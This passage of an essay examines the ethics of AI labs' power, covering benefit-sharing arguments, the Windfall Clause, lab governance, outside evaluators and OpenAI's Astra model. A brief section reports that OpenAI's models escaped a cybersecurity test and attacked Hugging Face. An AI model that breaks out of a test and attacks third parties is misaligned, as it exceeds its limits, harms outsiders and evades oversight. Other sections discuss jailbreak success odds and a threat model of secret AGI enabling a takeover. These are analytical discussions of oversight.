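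Other evidence points in the opposite direction. The title of a 2025 paper, *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, states its conclusion. The study covered only kind acts that would not improve the person's standing.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) is the clearest challenge to Acton. It combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on whether they helped, gave or cooperated. The results did not clearly differ between experiments that gave people a powerful role and those that only asked them to remember one, so weak methods alone may not explain the overall finding.

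The effect of feeling powerful depended on whether other people could see the act. Zhu and colleagues measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ. People who felt powerful were kinder than people who felt powerless by 0.75 of a standard deviation, a large difference, when others could see the act. They were less kind by 0.37 of a standard deviation when nobody could see it, though the margin of error just includes zero.

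These figures rest on only 10 results for visible acts and 13 for hidden ones, and several come from the same papers. The published table also has errors. One effect is listed as −0.88, which is outside its own confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.14. The finding about visibility is promising, but someone should check it before anyone bases a policy on it. If it's correct, making powerful people act in public would do some good even if they kept all their power.

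The evidence that power makes people bolder is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them selfish. The evidence that it stops them seeing other points of view is weaker still, at least in experiments that create a feeling of power by asking people to remember having it.

### From students to chief executives

Laboratory experiments may understate what power does to a chief executive. A leader in an experiment has power for about an hour and divides a few dollars among strangers, while a chief executive may hold power for twenty years, long enough to get used to it and surround herself with people who agree with her. But she also has a reputation, lawyers and a board, and she usually can't take money from her staff anonymously. Those checks might make her behave better than a student whom nobody can identify.

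She also wasn't chosen at random, so her behavior may owe as much to the character that helped her win power as to the power itself. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a German comparison of 76 people imprisoned for high-level white-collar crimes with 150 managers who were not in prison. The prisoners were more narcissistic, but they may have been so before they were promoted. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding whom to promote than for learning how promotion changes people.

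Holding an office can also have different effects from feeling powerful. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 245 samples and separated real power, such as a chief executive's, from the feeling of having influence. Real power made people feel powerful, which led them to act more freely, but it also directly led them to hold back. Perhaps people in high office know how much they have to lose. Rotterdam School of Management describes research that found a similar split, in which people who felt powerful were more likely to help others, while people who held high rank were less likely to.

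The best evidence about real office-holders comes from politics, where researchers can sometimes compare them with similar people who didn't get power. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared election winners in India with the runners-up in the same constituencies, using candidates' mandatory wealth declarations. The winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster per year. This suggests that office made them richer, but not necessarily greedier, since the runners-up might have done the same with the same opportunities.

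Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied mayors in Brazil, where the federal government audited the accounts of towns chosen by lottery. Mayors who could run for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who had reached their term limit, although both groups had much the same powers. This is better evidence for accountability than any laboratory experiment, because it comes from real mayors handling public money.

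Nobody has run a comparable test on billionaires or the heads of AI labs, and it would be hard to run one because there are so few of them. They also differ from the mayors in ways that could matter. A donor who spends her own money badly isn't stealing, and a founder may care more about her reputation than about money. But a founder who controls most of her company's votes is like a mayor in his last term in one respect, because nobody can vote her out.

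## Who has a claim to the gains from a new technology

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save a mother and her baby in a difficult birth. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. They hid the forceps in bags on the way to a birth and under drapes during it. Other doctors learned about forceps only in 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a pair he had invented himself. Within a decade forceps were becoming standard.

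In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, which halved the rate of injury in car accidents. Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Nobody could have forced the Chamberlens to share their invention, and Volvo shared its own without being forced to. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) use these cases to introduce a claim about what inventors owe. They argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no direct part in making it. Both work at Google DeepMind but write for themselves, not the company.

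They use "advanced" to mean technology that changes many areas of life and could do enormous good. Electricity qualifies and AI may, but forceps and seat belts are too narrow. They use "materially" to mean that people must actually receive something. For example, a free online medical adviser gives nothing to the two billion people without internet access.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, which differ in whom they cover and whom they charge.

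| Argument | Who has a claim | Does the claim end when people have the basics? | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People whose basic rights the technology could secure | Yes | States first, then whoever is able; on another view, everyone |
| Beneficence | Anyone the technology could benefit | No | Anyone who can do great good at little cost |
| Luck of birth | People with worse prospects through no fault of their own | No | States; on another view, companies and individuals too |
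| Shared knowledge | Everyone who contributes to knowledge, perhaps all of humanity | No | Those who build on that knowledge |
| Global economic institutions | People living under unfair economic rules | Only on some theories of justice | Rich countries and the main beneficiaries first, then others who can help |

### Need and benefit

Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and also protects the interests of inventors. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the more basic idea that people have rights to things such as food, health care and education. If a technology is the only or best available way to provide one of these, people who lack it have a claim to the technology. When the need is urgent, this claim can override the owner's right to exclusive control.

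This is a strong argument against the Chamberlens but a weaker one against today's AI labs, since the paper concedes that AI isn't yet necessary for securing most people's rights. It could become necessary, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology of the time. If AI made much better medicine cheap, people might come to have a right to it. The claim would still end once everyone had what the right required.

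The argument from beneficence has no such limit. It relies on something like Singer's moderate principle, that people ought to do great good when it requires little sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond to the possible objection that inventing advanced AI requires a great sacrifice, in money and in years of people's lives, by arguing that the sacrifice should be measured against the gain. If a lab gave up $10 billion and other people gained $1 trillion, the lab's sacrifice would be 1% of the gain.

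This reply removes much of the principle's appeal. Nearly everyone could accept the principle because it seemed to require only small sacrifices. If a large sacrifice counts as small whenever others gain far more, it comes close to Singer's strong principle, which many people reject. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that on Richard Miller's view the absolute size of the sacrifice always matters.

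When a lab decides how to share its gains, it has already spent the money on development, so sharing costs it only part of its profit. But people deciding whether to invest in the next invention will notice how the last investors fared.

### The luck of being born somewhere

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. The child did nothing to deserve this, and many philosophers think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. If the fortunate have a duty to reduce such unfairness, and access to technology strongly affects people's prospects, then the fortunate should use technology to make those prospects more equal.

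A sceptic can accept that the inequality is bad but deny that it gives anyone a duty. When rain falls on one farm and misses the next, the lucky farmer has not wronged his neighbour. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness gives people weighty reasons to act, but don't claim to have an argument that would persuade someone who disagrees. They add that duties of justice may have other sources.

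Even if the duty exists, a rich country could fulfil it by sending money. One reply is that rich countries are not sending nearly enough, and that technology has an unusually large effect on what people can do later in life.

The argument also applies to fewer people than its authors suggest. They call it global because it can apply to people who are not very badly off. But a banker's daughter born in Zurich has had better luck than almost anyone, so it is hard to see how unfairness in the lottery of birth could entitle her to a share of the gains.

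### The debt for other people's knowledge

Modern computers use a logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before anyone could build the machines. AI labs also depend on public universities, on miners who dig up rare minerals, and on the vast amount of writing they use to train their models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from this that people who take from a common stock of knowledge should add to it, and that people who contribute to an invention should get something back.

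People usually add to the stock of knowledge by publishing their findings. Publishing isn't always safe, for example when a model could help someone design a virus, but a lab in that position can give people useful services instead. On this view, developers of very important technologies should also put some of their returns into the health and education of the people who will sustain science in future.

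Nozick, who defended justly acquired fortunes, also argued that receiving a benefit you did not ask for creates no duty to give something in return. He imagines that your neighbours take turns running a public address system, each entertaining the others for a day with music and stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather do something else. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day.

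Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI labs do much more than open a window. They collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, which is more like recording the neighbours' broadcasts and selling them. They add that Nozick was discussing duties that others may enforce. Someone could have a duty of fairness to contribute even if nobody may force them to.

The difference between overhearing something and exploiting it seems to matter, but it doesn't settle how large the debt is or how a lab should pay it. A novelist exploits a language that other people made, but few would say she owes every English speaker a royalty. She may give enough back by writing the book. A lab could say the same about a model it sells cheaply, and whether it was right would depend on how much of the gain its customers received.

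It's also doubtful that everyone has contributed. A baby, or a fisherman on a remote island, may have done nothing to bring about a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, in which case even the fisherman is owed something for the metals in the computers. They also argue that nobody can trace all the contributions, so the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits.

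The second suggestion is sensible policy, but it doesn't prove that the fisherman has a claim. If a shop overcharged most of its customers and lost its records, it might refund everyone, including people it had charged correctly. The shop would pay those people because it couldn't tell them apart from the others, not because it owed them money.

Risk gives the fisherman a better claim. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose aims for states, AI companies and others. According to the summary *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, one aim is that anyone forced to bear a risk should get a share of any reward. If advanced AI might kill everyone, the fisherman bears that risk whether or not he helped build the AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this argument but don't develop it.

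### Unfair rules in the world economy

The last of the five arguments treats the world economy as something like a state. Its members cooperate by trading, its rules carry penalties, and nobody can easily opt out. Many philosophers think a state with these features must distribute its advantages fairly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the world economy fails even undemanding tests of fairness. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while harming those in poor ones. Whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil, and the rest of the world will treat the sale as valid.

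The obvious remedy is to change the rules, since giving a dictatorship's citizens free AI does nothing to stop the dictator selling their oil. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that rich countries should reform the rules, but think that when those countries don't, some of the responsibility passes to others who benefit from the system or have the power to help. Labs benefit from the system, so on Young's theory they would share responsibility for reform. The argument therefore supports a duty on labs to do something, but it doesn't show that they should do more than oil companies, banks or governments, which may have much more influence over the rules.

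### Paying people enough to invent

Nozick would probably have defended the Chamberlens. He argued that a medical researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms leaves nobody worse off than if he had never made it. But he didn't think an inventor had the right to stop someone who invented the same thing independently, as Palfijn did, from using it. He suggested that patents should expire about when somebody else would have made the discovery. If several labs are a few months apart, the first lab's patent would last only a few months.

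Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others for their effort and skill, but deny that inventors may keep all the gains. Owning something gives everyone else a duty not to use it, and they think defenders of exclusive ownership must explain how one person could impose that duty on the whole world just by inventing something.

Inventors also need a reason to invent. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $100 billion, for an average return of $20 billion. If investors had to give away more than half the proceeds, they would expect to lose money. Sensible investors would then stay out, and there would be no gains for anyone to share.

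This is a good objection to taking most of the proceeds from every project, but inventors have often kept only a small part of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value they created in the second half of the twentieth century, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want inventors to get a fair return, both as a matter of fairness and to encourage future invention, and they leave the amount to be settled case by case.

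They are equally flexible about how to share the gains. A company might give its technology away, charge poor countries less or hand over money, and an ordinary market may be enough if prices are low. They doubt that markets alone will be enough for AI, because many places lack the computers and power supplies to run it and companies have little reason to design products for people who can't pay. They therefore recommend investing in infrastructure, developing applications with people in poor countries, and working with governments and international bodies. They conclude that in nearly every case that resembles the present world, "something significant is owed to all".

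### From a principle to a percentage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 28* explains, he wanted people to agree on it early, before they knew who would gain most. A founder with a one-in-ten chance of winning a race has a selfish reason to accept a rule that the winner must share, but she loses that reason once she is ahead. One reader of the guide predicted that everybody would support the principle beforehand and that the leader would then refuse to share.

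A binding contract could make it harder for the leader to refuse. Bostrom suggested that a company might promise to distribute any profits above a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a schedule of payments, and a longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) expanded on it. Companies would sign voluntarily, before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. They would owe a set percentage of the profits in each band, as with income tax, but the bands would grow with the world economy.

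| Part of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the example from the 2019 paper, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

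The company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar, so it still has a reason to earn more. Signing is also cheap for a company that will probably never make such profits. If it has a 1% chance of making them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. They argue that American law would let directors accept this cost, because courts judge a decision by its expected cost when it was made. Even Friedman might have approved, if the promise won enough goodwill from staff, customers and governments to benefit the shareholders.

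The clause requires very little until profits become extraordinary. With world output at $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of that profit. This is far from "something significant" for everyone. Even $488 billion would come to only about $49 each for 10 billion people. Divided among the poorest billion, it would come to $488 each, which is more than five months' income for someone living on $3 a day. The argument from beneficence favours giving the money to the poorest, although most people would then get nothing from the fund and would have to benefit in some other way, such as through cheaper goods.

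Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better, but point out that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that taxes mostly benefit people in the country that collects them. They also worry that companies would use accounting tricks or break the contract, and admit that the clause can't prevent this by itself.

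A company might also refuse to sign for fear that rivals who hadn't signed would overtake it. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied this with a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI. They found that companies gained from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and joined more often when the race was more dangerous. If the winner has to share, losing is less bad, so companies have less reason to neglect safety to win. Real executives may not behave like the companies in the model, especially if they care about winning for its own sake.

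OpenAI helped pay for the 2020 report. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which published it, planned to discuss the ideas further with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group. No leading lab appears to have signed the clause since. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh still list a related idea, a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, among proposals for the future. Donors announced funds and gifts of shares in 2026, but these are separate promises.

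### Gains without a say

All of this concerns sharing benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set aside whether people have a right to say how others govern a technology, though they think such a right probably exists. A lab could therefore satisfy the claim they describe and still make every decision itself. The word "democratise" can obscure this difference, because *Democratising AI* (2023) lists the wider distribution of profits as one of its meanings. A company that shared its profits more widely could truthfully say it was democratising AI without giving anyone a vote.

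A contract would at least be better than gifts that depend on the company's goodwill. Under the Windfall Clause, the body that distributes the money is a party to the contract, so it could enforce the company's promise. But that body would have no say over whether the company released a dangerous model.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Pope Leo XIV in support of common ownership of natural resources, but his position also covers technology. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he starts from the Catholic teaching that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family. People may own property, but this right is always subordinate to everyone's right to use those goods. Leo applies the teaching to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. When a few people hold these without adequate sharing and access, he writes, the imbalance contradicts the purpose of the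 goods.

He does not call for abolishing private ownership of technology, but he is stricter about data. He suggests managing it as a shared good and says its ownership "cannot be left solely in private hands", because many people contribute to it. This reason is close to the argument from shared knowledge, and someone who doesn't believe in God could accept it. His wider claim about algorithms is harder to defend without the religious premise. Someone who wrote an algorithm may reasonably ask why it belongs in the same category as soil and water, which nobody made.

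Leo also wants people to share control. He says that technical power does not automatically give anyone the right to govern, and that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. He calls for independent checks, transparency about algorithms and ways for people to challenge decisions. He also wants communities to help make choices, not only oversee standards that others have set. A lab that gave away half its profits would still not be sharing control in this sense if it alone decided what its models could do.

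## What the positions demand of AI labs

The six positions on power require different combinations of actions from AI labs. A lab could delay a model or refuse to release it, tell the public what its models can do, let outsiders check its work, share its profits, or give other people a share in its decisions.

| Position | Hold back | Disclose | Accept outside checks | Share benefits | Share control |
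|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity principle | When this prevents more harm than it causes | When outsiders could use the information to prevent harm | When they reduce harm | Yes, with people in serious need | Only if it gives better results |
| Nearness argument | Yes, from acts that would injure people | Yes, to the people affected | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Humility argument | Yes, when nobody could undo a mistake | Yes, to get better advice | Yes | Not required | Yes, at least a veto over what nobody can undo |
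| Objection to domination | Yes, under rules that others enforce | Yes | Yes, if the checkers can act | Not enough | Yes, through law, appeals or votes |
| Stewardship | Unless someone worse would take over | When it is safe | Disputed | Yes | Only if it makes good use more likely |
| No special duties | Yes, from imposing unfair risks | The risks it imposes, and whatever it promised | Disputed | Only if it promised to | Disputed |

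The nearness argument supports sharing benefits if a lab is like a trustee, but sharing control if it is more like the man at the tiller.

Stewards want the most competent people to decide, but they can still have a reason to accept outside checks. A steward who runs a lab needs evidence of competence, and a good inspector could supply it. She could consistently refuse an inspector who knew less than her staff and had the power to overrule them.

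A sceptic thinks a lab may keep its profits and choose its own customers. But because he also thinks no one may impose unfair risks on others, he may have to accept inspections, and even some public control over how much risk the lab takes, though not over its prices.

Every position therefore gives a lab some reason to let outsiders check its work, so a lab couldn't justify refusing all inspection by choosing one position over another.

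### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promises to use any influence it has over AGI for everyone's benefit. Unusually, it also promises to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if that project is careful, has good values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

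OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had good values, so the promise is easy to avoid. Sam Altman left it out of the new principles he published for the company in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the company had agreed to follow its principles as a condition of restructuring in October 2025.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the other conditions. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not what shareholders stand to gain. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in this case means all of humanity,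 although only Delaware's voters elect her.

The foundation is less independent than this suggests. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, so they have to oversee a company they help to run. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

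The best evidence that the foundation has real control is Kolter's testimony that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance. The evidence from July 2026 is less encouraging, because OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI needed a week to realise they were its own. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it.

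The public doesn't know whether anyone told the safety committee about these warnings. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. A right to stop releases does little good when the danger comes from a model that the company is still testing, unless somebody tells the committee in time.

OpenAI's rules also differ in who can enforce them. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, requires it to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level until it has adequate safeguards. In May 2026 it published a second framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls the second framework weaker, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI has already released to others. But California can punish OpenAI for breaking it. Someone who objects to domination would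 therefore give more weight to the weaker promise, because OpenAI can't simply decide to stop keeping it.

### The pledge to pause and the excuse of competition

Anthropic has given some control to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. This separates the overseers from the people they oversee better than OpenAI's overlapping boards do. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the public cannot vote for the trustees.

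In 2023 Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The change may have been honest, since a company that no longer expects to keep a promise shouldn't go on making it. But a stopping condition is supposed to keep a company from acting on its own later excuses, and it can't do that if the company can remove the condition before it applies.

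Labs defend such decisions by pointing to their competitors. Continuations describes the usual defence, in which the head of a lab says she would slow down if it were up to her, but that this would leave the field to someone irresponsible. The blog replies that competition limits these leaders' power but doesn't remove it, because only a few people matter in the race.

The defence also excuses a lab from some duties more convincingly than from others. If a lab would lose its lead and half its customers by pausing for six months, it has a serious reason not to pause alone. But that is a poor reason to hide the results of safety tests, which the lab could publish without falling six months behind.

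The defence is weaker still if the competitors would all prefer to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips labs use to train their models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". If labs are racing only because of each other, they should support laws that would slow everyone equally.

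They signed something much weaker than such a law. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI joined a voluntary White House accord and promised to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) points out that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife had given $25 million to a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The group is spending on at least 48 races for Congress. OpenAI says that the gift was personal, and Brockman has written that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. A person can support some rules and oppose others, but if he helps to defeat rules that would also bind his rivals, he can't use those rivals as his excuse.

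Altman set a stricter standard a week before the accord, when he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Two weeks earlier, Christiano (2026) had written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Taken literally, Altman's standard rules out the argument that a lab may take a catastrophic risk because a rival would take a bigger one.

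### Letting inspectors in

Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

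Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal tools. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but can make it remove information in categories agreed beforehand. User data, legal matters and model design are off limits.

Anthropic made a more awkward first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. An evaluator that might lose a large customer by writing a harsh report has much the same conflict of interest as an employee.

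OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

These arrangements are progress on disclosure and outside checks, but the labs keep control. If METR concludes that a model is too dangerous, it can tell the public, but it can't stop the release. A lab that invited inspectors could presumably stop inviting them. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, served legal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about their safety incidents, and the companies can't cancel those demands.

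### Asking the public

In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be settled by democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs". Labs have tried this on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. In tests, this model was less biased than one trained on the company's own rules, and about as good at language and maths.

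Anthropic wasn't bound to use the public's rules in its products, though it later added one principle from the project, about respecting disabled people, to the rules for its Claude models. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic methods. Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which 1,545 people from four countries discussed chatbots. Both companies were also free to ignore the results.

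These experiments show that ordinary people can write usable rules, but not that a company would accept a rule it disliked. They also don't answer Abiri's objection that a company can't authorise its own power.

One objection to going further is that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people, but a lab could start without one. It could choose 1,000 people by lot, give them time and expert advice, and promise beforehand to adopt any rule that two-thirds of them supported, unless an outside safety body publicly explained why the rule was dangerous. The promise would bind the lab on only a few questions.

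### Who gets the strongest version of Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a version that reviews and repairs code. This version refuses more advanced requests, such as building a working attack to demonstrate a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers would get the stronger features first, and more defenders would get them later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not explain how the company would choose the testers.

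Altman had written in the spring that AGI was like a "ring of power", and that the answer was to share the technology so widely that nobody had the ring. Astra shows why this can't be the whole answer. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests. If an attacker could make ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, his chance of succeeding at least once would be

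1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and watches suspicious accounts, so this is not an estimate of the actual danger. But it shows why a lab that gives everyone the strongest version wouldn't want to rely on refusals alone.

Under the capacity principle, OpenAI should choose the organisations that can prevent the most harm. These might include volunteers who maintain widely used software and companies that run power grids, and they may not be the customers who would pay the most. OpenAI sees sales of cyber-defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), so it has a financial reason to choose differently. The harm that caution can cause also matters under this principle, because a hospital that isn't chosen may keep using software with a flaw that Astra could have found.

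The nearness argument applies most clearly to what OpenAI already knows. During its tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in other people's software, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Keeping quiet would have been wrong, even though OpenAI hadn't created the flaws and nobody had hired it to look for them.

Stewards would mostly approve of the small group, since each additional user adds to the risk of misuse. They should also notice that OpenAI itself has full access, no matter who else does. Sceptics would say nobody has a right to OpenAI's product, so the company may choose its testers as it likes. But if OpenAI gave the strongest features to a careless company and criminals got hold of them, even a sceptic could say OpenAI had wronged the victims by exposing them to that risk.

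The humility argument supports starting small, because OpenAI can admit more testers next month but can't undo an attack on a hospital. It gives less support to letting OpenAI alone choose the next testers. Knowing how to build Astra doesn't help OpenAI judge whether a bank in New York needs protection more urgently than a water company in Kenya, because that isn't a technical question. Those who object to domination would add that the water company now has a reason not to criticise OpenAI if it hopes to get access.

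Labs have already made different decisions about how widely to release a model, and no public rule determined which company was right. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 50 organisations earlier in 2026, while OpenAI planned to offer a cybersecurity model called GPT-5.5-Cyber more widely, including to governments and operators of critical infrastructure.

A better arrangement would divide the decision between OpenAI and a public body. OpenAI knows the most about what Astra can do, so it should be able to reject an applicant whose security is too weak. The public body should write and publish the criteria for choosing among the rest. Applicants OpenAI rejects should get a short explanation and an impartial review, remedies Abiri recommends for important decisions by automated systems.

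It is harder to say which public body should choose. The American government could act quickly, but it might favour American companies, and its spies might want some flaws left unfixed. An international body would be fairer to the water company in Kenya, but could take years to set up. In the meantime, OpenAI could publish its criteria, let a panel from several countries hear appeals, and set a date by which it would hand over the choice. Someone other than OpenAI should be able to say when the emergency has ended.

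### Secrecy and what staff owe

Outsiders can't check a model they have never heard of. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that three to nine months typically pass between a lab first having an important capability and announcing it. He expects labs to keep AGI secret for longer, while they use it to build still more capable systems. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. If they judged correctly, they might have enough power to take over the government.

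He once believed that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that foreign governments will find out much of what the public doesn't know, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project while it was still secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo wants labs to publish what their best systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers study them under close monitoring, but he doesn't want labs to give the models away. He accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions. But disclosure would make it easier for others to claim a share in those decisions, since people have to know about a release before they can veto it.

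If a lab keeps a danger secret, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. They have usually promised to keep the company's secrets, and this promise creates a special duty. But it can't oblige them to help conceal a serious danger to other people, for the same reason that a contract can't oblige a hit man to kill. An employee who publishes everything she knows, however, might also reveal how to carry out an attack. That risk is lower if she instead tells an evaluator who has agreed to protect sensitive details.

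A dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters whether staff can safely talk to outside evaluators. Around the time of the White House accord, the company dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information. Two of the researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public doesn't know what they shared, so it can't judge who is right. But Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reposted CNBC report, quotes Balesni as saying that his former colleagues are afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from them,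 however much formal access the evaluators have.

William Saunders, who compared his work at OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, offers principles for staff who face dangerous decisions. They should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can, and at least involve people who don't stand to gain from the decision. They should not impose large risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a benefit. Saunders suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, because the estimates could be badly wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks that a release will kill 100 people and save 110. She shouldn't approve it, because a small error in either number could mean that it kills more people than it saves. If she thinks it will save 1,000, she might be able to approve it, provided she is confident that her estimates aren't wrong by a factor of ten.

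When staff can't uphold their principles, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave, but leaving can weaken opposition inside a company. While OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, he and several colleagues argued that the company should promise not to release highly dangerous systems unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. He later resigned, and reports that many or all of the people who spoke up in that discussion have left too. Fewer people may therefore be there to object the next time an executive asks whether the company might want to release such a system.

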